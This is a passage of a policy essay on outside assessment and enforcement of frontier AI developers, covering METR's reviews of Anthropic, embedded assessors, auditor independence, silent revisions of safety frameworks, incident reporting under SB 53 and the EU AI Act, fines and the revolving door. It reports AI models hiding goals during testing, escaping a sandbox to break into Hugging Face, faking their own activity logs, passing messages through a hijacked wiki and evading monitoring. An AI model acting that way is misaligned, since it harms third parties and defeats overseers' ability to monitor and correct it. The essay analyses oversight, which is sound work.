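Most outside testers have worked through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, so the tests could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

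By September, reliance on company evidence had grown. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1, but based its assessment mainly on material Anthropic supplied: scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. As models become too capable for the available tests to measure, an assessor with only API access has to rely more on the company it is assessing.

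Rare behavior is also hard to catch this way. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, the chance that 1,000 tests all come out clean is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

A company whose internal agents carry out a million tasks would see the behavior about 100 times.

More tests would solve that problem unless the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model hiding a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that it would pass every test whether or not it has one. After a thousand clean results, the assessor should still put the chance at 10%.

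Looking inside the model could help. A linear probe is a simple detector that researchers train on a model's internal activity. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If a check of a whole model were as reliable as the lower figure, a clean result would reduce the 10% to

(10% × 5%) ÷ (10% × 5% + 90% × 99%) ≈ 0.6%

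This is optimistic, because the researchers knew which responses were deceptive, and a probe trained on staged deception might miss real deception. Seth and Sankarapu consider such methods too immature to close the gap alone. The methods also require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which an assessor can't get through an ordinary interface.

### Deeper access to models and records

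In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it secret information about how the companies used them. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (summarized in METR's *Progress Report March*, 2026). An assessor with access only to public models could hardly have reached that conclusion.

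Records also let an assessor check a company's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because newer evidence, including its own evaluations, supported it. A yes-or-no certificate would have recorded METR's agreement without showing that it depended on evidence outside the report.

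### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic published its next, more ambitious report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August with some passages removed. Among other things, it covers the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would probably do little harm, and that a severe unknown fault affecting all of a model's behavior was very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from any remaining problems.

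In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Anthropic showed them only the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to cut passages from the review or block it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

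The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

They agreed because the model's capabilities were limited. That reason gets weaker with every more capable model, whereas safeguards that worked well might keep working for the next one. Anthropic has released at least one more capable model since.

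The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples remain secret, but a hypothetical case shows how omissions can do this. Suppose a company records 20 incidents, of which its monitoring caught 14. It removes five of the six failures from the public version because each could help someone evade the monitoring. Readers then see 14 catches in 15 incidents, or 93%, when the true rate is 70%. Each removal may be justified, but the company could correct the false impression by publishing the total numbers of incidents and catches without the details.

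If a company has the right to block a review, readers should give less weight to any favorable review that appears, because the company could have suppressed unfavorable ones. In this case the published review was quite critical, which counts in Anthropic's favor.

That autumn METR got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

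METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would have had trouble seeing how close this judgment was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private report gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

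Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature in this field. A financial auditor applies agreed accounting rules, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy does more damage when evidence is this ambiguous, because other scientists can't try a different interpretation. Letting a second assessor examine the same evidence independently would partly make up for this.

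### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving assessors roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's offices. A remote assessor has to know what to ask for, while someone on site can notice something odd in a log, ask the engineer responsible, and run a test that afternoon. Sensitive material also stays on the company's premises.

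In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The staff could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to analyze that they had to hand substantial parts of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

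Anthropic announced a longer arrangement on October 15. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that the company can't veto their published analysis. Anthropic can still make redactions, as the November assessment showed.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors examine at least three things: how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. They want the assessment to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not a finding that merely embarrasses it, and the assessor would say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Serious problems the company left unresolved would go to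 its board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

That last step is the least developed. An assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement who discovers a serious danger may have no lawful way to tell anyone outside the company. The contract should name an official whom the assessor may always contact, and a statute should protect assessors who do so.

Working alongside a company's staff also creates loyalties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic, and also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

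There is little evidence that METR is actually biased, since it has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's reasoning in public. But it has also agreed each time that the risk was low, and nobody yet knows how it would behave if it thought a model should not be released. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR relies on an agreement with the company, while the bank supervisors Amodei offered as a precedent have legal authority.

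### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor inside a company depends on employees who will explain things. On October 9, 2026, within weeks of Sam Altman's promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.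 In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages that would settle the dispute are confidential. The two accounts may be compatible. A company needs limits on what its staff send to outsiders, and an employee whose job is to inform an assessor could cross an unclear limit in good faith.

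Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. Assessors often learn most from what employees volunteer, such as a warning that a test was badly designed or that a particular log is worth checking. An employee who fears dismissal can answer every formal question truthfully but leave out such remarks, and the assessor may never notice.

The law offers little protection to employees who talk to private assessors. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger, but only when they report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to deal with it. Lawmakers could add registered assessors to that list. The assessment contract should also state what staff may share without asking, who decides doubtful cases, and that the company will tell the assessor if it disciplines anyone over contact with them.

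### Who chooses and pays the assessor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best experimental evidence on this question. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

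The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the factories, chosen at random, under the existing system. For the rest they changed several things:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements;
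- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeated measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Pollution from factories in the treatment group fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. Random assignment makes it very likely that the reform caused these improvements, but the trial can't fully separate the effects of the reform's parts, since factories got most of them together.

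The finding that auditors flatter the clients who choose and pay them probably carries over to AI. The remedy carries over less well, partly because there are so few clients. Suppose an assessor has N clients who each pay the same fee f. An honest bad report loses one of them, at a cost of f. A false report keeps that client but has a probability p of exposure, in which case the assessor loses all N. Honesty then pays if

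p × N × f > f, so p > 1/N

A 1% chance of exposure is enough to deter an assessor with 100 clients. With four clients the chance must exceed 25%, and with only one the threat doesn't work at all. A regulator overseeing a handful of developers would therefore have to repeat far more of the assessors' work than the Gujarat regulator did, or impose fines much larger than the assessors' fees.

An auditor with many clients can still be too lenient with one of them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000. That was only about 1% of Andersen's revenue, but Enron was a huge client for the partners in its Houston office. Those partners approved Enron's misleading accounts, and the scandal destroyed Andersen.

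A soot measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgment that an AI company's monitoring is adequate. Engineers can return to a chimney with the same instrument, and a second team can rerun a test on a stored copy of a model. But the judgment about monitoring doesn't rest on an instrument reading, and an honest second assessor might well disagree with it. Assigning assessors at random also does little if only two or three organizations are qualified to do the work.

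METR avoids some of the problem by not charging, as in its unpaid assessment of Mythos 5.1. But an unpaid assessor still depends on the company for access, and one whose reputation depends on seeing secret evidence has much to lose if a developer stops inviting it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. It names Anthropic's other evaluators as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring its Claude models to business customers. Accenture can still do honest work, but if the partnership is worth more than the evaluation contract, Accenture could lose more than its evaluation fee by reporting bad news.

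Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of such financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. With few assessors available, appointing them for fixed periods may help more than assigning them at random. A regulator could appoint an assessor for three years, pay it from a levy on developers, and forbid the developer to end the contract early. The assessor could then report bad news in the first year without losing the second year's income, although it might still grow more cautious as renewal approached.

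### Private assessors and government testers

| | Private assessors | Government testers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Close to current research, and free to hire quickly | Access to classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, but often slower hiring and lower pay |
| Independence | Exposed to pressure from the companies that grant access or pay fees | Free of company fees, but exposed to political pressure |
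| Capacity | Small teams that can expand if somebody pays | Set by the public budget |
| Authority | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the law: strong at the EU AI Office, absent at CAISSI |

Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors because relying entirely on governments would require more technical expertise, capacity and speed than governments may have. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI or study how to assess it, including METR, so they have an interest in the answer. Their concern about capacity is reasonable, since CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. But METR's team at Anthropic has six people, and Illinois's annual audits will add to the demand from 2028. Neither sector has enough qualified people yet, and both would recruit from much the same group.

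Government testers are hardest to replace when the information needed to assess a danger is classified. For example, a private assessor may not be able to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct. Private specialists probably have the advantage for now in assessing a developer's training and monitoring. Their independence also differs usefully from a government tester's, because a president who wants a finding softened has less power over a nonprofit than over a federal laboratory, while a developer has less power over the laboratory.

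Financial auditing combines the two. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects private auditors and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Its staff could repeat a random sample of private assessments, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. They would need a legal right to see everything the private assessor saw, including the passages the developer had removed from the public version.

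## Enforcing a requirement and keeping it from weakening

An outside assessor usually checks a developer against the current text of its safety framework. If the developer has relaxed that text since the last check, it can pass with weaker safeguards. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Neither rule requires the developer to list every commitment it has altered.

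### Changes that companies do not announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much these explanations leave out. Zhu collected the published frameworks of 12 developers, seven of which had at least two versions to compare, and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. The commitments ranged in strength from "we must" to "we may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would happen after a test result.

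For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the explanation mentioned the commitment or its general type but not what happened to it, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two versions of the "silent revision rate":

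strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is therefore 31%, or 67% if partly announced changes are included. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened promises it used to make regardless of what its rivals did, but it did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

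| Revision | Material changes | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
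| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (a South Korean internet company), 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no explanation for any of its revisions. Across the eight pairs in the table, readers could not fully identify 64% of material changes from the company's account and would have found no hint of 30%.

Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments, across all 12 pairs, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthening, these changes would make up 48% of the total. So the study shows that existing commitments tend to erode, but not that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Counting changes can't settle that, because losing one promise to stop a release may matter more than gaining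 ten promises to hold meetings.

Companies also disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs. One version of Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous acceleration of AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not infer that companies intended to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the changes they set out to make and overlook the others.

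Zhu designed the categories and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the reliability checks, but their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Two of these models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreement on whether the company had announced the changes was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for a tentative conclusion is 0.667.

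Nearly all those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. They mainly affect the 64%, so the 30% is safer to quote. Both figures also depend on the unit counted, and fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

SB 53's requirement to justify changes has not visibly helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed after, but eight revisions are too few to draw a conclusion about the law.

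Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, which is a copy with all the edits marked, meets most of this requirement and takes almost no effort to produce. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu found that the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose omitted two.

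A redline also marks every trivial edit, so a company could hide an important change among hundreds of minor ones. A drafter should therefore ask for both a redline and a list of changes, and require developers to keep old versions online. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so nobody outside the company can check that document's changelog. A law could give the list some force by keeping each old commitment enforceable until the developer has listed its replacement.

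### Promises too vague to break

A company can document its revisions perfectly and still promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

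Low scores against aviation's standards are partly to be expected, because aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The scores measure only what companies put in writing, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a vague document.

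The scores date from December 2025, and at least six of the 12 developers have since revised their frameworks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Anthropic's 34% was given to a version that is no longer in force, and the ranking is not a sound basis for comparing today's frameworks.

Vague wording led to a dispute within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. They thought the risk rating OpenAI had given the model called for more safeguards. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the company should have admitted departing from its framework or updated it before the release.

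Stelling and colleagues noted that it was unclear what would count as violating a framework. If developers can use ambiguity as a defense, they have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance contract against the insurer that wrote it, and a statute could apply the same rule to safety frameworks.

### Who has to hear about an incident

Incident reports let a regulator learn of a failure without waiting for the next audit. California and the EU define the duty differently.

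| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; for signatories of the Code, between two and 15 days depending on the harm, and five for a cybersecurity breach |
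| Who is told | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

New York and Illinois use California's definition. In the EU, a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason to delay reporting.

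Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through whether California's law required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Three of its four categories need actual harm of a kind that nobody suffered here. That left deception, which has to meet three conditions at once:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
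- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior;
- the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and not their honesty. They were unsure about the first condition and most doubtful about the third, because the attack did limited damage and injured nobody.

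On August 10 an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Later that month METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes the first condition much easier to meet than it appeared at the hearing. Whether the hack meets the third condition is still debatable, though SB 53 names an autonomous cyberattack as one route to catastrophe.

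Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law requires a report only if a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, when officials need the report to find that out. They would extend the duty to report to unexpected behavior and security failures that cause no harm, and let an agency adjust the list of reportable events as it learns. Because a company in a crisis has more urgent work than paperwork, they suggest a short notice first and a full account later.

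In the EU, the legal difficulty is whether the AI Act's reporting duty covers unreleased models. The duty begins once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the incident was an internal one it had never released. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, still considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the unreleased model, so the fact that one model was unreleased may not exempt the whole incident.

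The regulators with the clearest information got it partly because OpenAI chose to give it to them. Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before the incidents became public, as had Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during tests, according to Euronext. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

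In another incident, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not disclose the filing date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident weeks before they discussed it publicly. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

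Outside researchers, not OpenAI, had found the activity on the wiki. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't cover incidents a company fails to notice, and it gives the company a slight incentive not to look. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to fill this gap by requiring developers to monitor models for break-ins and similar incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the head of an AI control company who thought such a duty could protect the public and also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold could exempt the smallest of them, but a company that trains a model able to break into other people's systems has little basis for saying it is too small to monitor that model.

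### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office's enforcement powers, which include questioning company staff, took effect on August 2. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees and users to report violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that in late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act.

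In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), and it had not fined anyone.

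Any case will have to overcome the Act's exemption for research. Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already disputing the law's reach in October because the break-ins happened during testing. Stanciuc relays a possible answer from people familiar with the matter, who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that theory fails, it will show that the EU's rules don't cover the stage at which these models did their damage, and legislators could then amend the text.

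Staffing also limits enforcement. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. Spending four months on letters is not slow for an office of that size, but the office won't be able to pursue many serious cases at once.

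By early December, California had announced no penalty under SB 53, though Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. He was already building an AI accountability program in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

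States without a frontier AI law have used older ones. Fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced. Alabama then subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These laws have no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They don't fit the case well, though, because the victim was another company and the main model was not on sale to consumers. Still, a subpoena can uncover facts that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

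### When a small fine is enough

At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in about $128,000 a minute, so it earns SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum is in a different class:

3% × $68 billion a year ≈ $2 billion, or about 11 days of sales

The EU calculates its maximum fine as a percentage of sales in the previous financial year, which helps companies that grow quickly. If sales had quadrupled since then, the maximum would be about $0.5 billion.

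Both maximum fines should be compared with the gain from a breach, not just with revenue. By the earlier estimate, a company would gain about $1.1 billion by skipping a 60-day delay. Even if a California court treated each of the 60 days as a separate violation, the fines would total only $60 million. The EU's $2 billion maximum would outweigh that gain if the company thought it had more than a 55% chance of paying the full amount. That seems unlikely, because the regulator is new and would have to argue over a legal exemption.

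A small fine can be enough to enforce a duty that is cheap to meet. Suppose an incident report takes $50,000 of staff time to prepare. If not filing it carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, not filing costs the company $100,000 on average, so filing is cheaper. The same reasoning applies to publishing a redline or keeping old versions online. But if news of the incident would cost the company $20 million in sales, the fine is too small. Keeping incident reports confidential at first, as California does, reduces that loss, so a smaller fine can be effective.

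A public finding that a company broke the law can hurt it more than the fine does. Business customers and government buyers may ask about the finding, and a company preparing to sell shares may have to explain it to investors. Inside the company, a lawyer is more likely to win an argument with a sales team by citing a clear legal duty than by citing good practice alone. These effects depend on publicity and a clear violation, so a confidential settlement over an ambiguous promise would produce few of them.

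Small fines can even backfire. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day care centers in Israel that began charging parents a small fine for picking up their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw it as a service they could buy, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. This finding may not apply as well to companies, since one with many lawyers probably considered the price of a breach from the start. But a developer that has been following its framework partly out of a sense of obligation could come to treat a $1 million penalty as the cost of an exception.

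When a duty is expensive to obey, an order works better than a modest fine. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, while California's SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. By the earlier rough estimate, withdrawing two models in June may have cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion, 1,200 times SB 53's maximum penalty. Unlike a fine, a withdrawal also takes the model out of use while officials find out what went wrong.

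## What happens when people move between government and AI companies

Regulators need staff who understand frontier models, and many people who do have worked for the companies that build them. Companies also hire officials who know how government works. These moves can affect a rule in several ways, some of which improve it, though critics of this "revolving door" often treat each move as a sign of regulatory capture.

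### Five mechanisms and how to tell them apart

An official who comes from industry may bring expertise, sympathy for former colleagues, or both. An official who hopes to leave for industry may go easy on a possible employer. But the same hope can make an official stricter, because strict enforcement displays skill, and companies will pay well for someone who can explain a complicated rule. After leaving, a former official can sell contacts with people still in office.

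| Mechanism | What researchers should see if it is at work |
|---|---|
| Expertise brought in | Better decisions about every company, with no favor to the old employer |
| Sympathy carried over | Leniency towards the old employer or industry, strongest at first |
| Leniency in hope of a job | Favors to companies that might hire the official, especially when they are recruiting |
| Toughness or complexity that raises market value | Stricter enforcement or more complicated rules from officials who later leave |
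| Contacts sold after leaving | Earnings that fall when the contact leaves office |

A company might want to hire the official in any of these cases, so the hire alone doesn't show which one applies. How officials respond to a new limit on their later jobs is more informative. They should become stricter if they had been lenient in the hope of a job, and more lenient if they had been strict to impress employers.

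### Lobbyists whose senator left

The evidence is clearest for contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. American lobbying firms had to report their revenue from each client every six months, so the researchers could follow each lobbyist's business from 1998 to 2008. When a politician left Congress, they compared the change in business for lobbyists who had once worked for that politician with the change for other former staff from the same party and chamber.

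When a senator left office, revenue fell by 24% for a lobbyist connected to that senator, or about $182,000 a year for a typical practice. The drop came within six months, and revenue was still about 20% lower three years later. The departure didn't reduce what the lobbyist knew about lawmaking, so clients had evidently been paying for access. The loss reached 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee, while lobbyists whose senator sat on neither of the two main money committees had no measurable loss.

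Only 88 lobbyists in the sample lost their connection to a senator, and the average effect of losing a connection to a House member was too small to distinguish from chance. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also had no direct evidence that clients got the laws they paid for. The 76% of revenue that remains after a 24% drop may come from a lobbyist's expertise, other contacts or both.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

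The best evidence that officials are lenient before they move to industry comes from the US patent office. The office assigns each application to a specialized group and then, more or less at random, to an examiner in that group, so examiners can't pick easy applications from firms they like. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file the applications.

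In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched about 1.02 million patent decisions with the examiners' later employers. They compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. At the lower figure, applications that would normally produce 67 patents produced about 75.

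Patent examiners favored their future employers, other firms in the same postal district as those employers, and firms near the university they had attended, where they were more likely to look for work. Respect for a firm's work could explain why an examiner would both approve its applications and want a job there, but probably not this wider pattern. The favoritism was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Later inventors cited the patents granted to future employers 21–27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

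Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern as a secret bargain. They can't say whether the patent office would be better off without the revolving door, because the prospect of a good private job may attract more capable examiners and make them work harder.

### Two answers from one regulator

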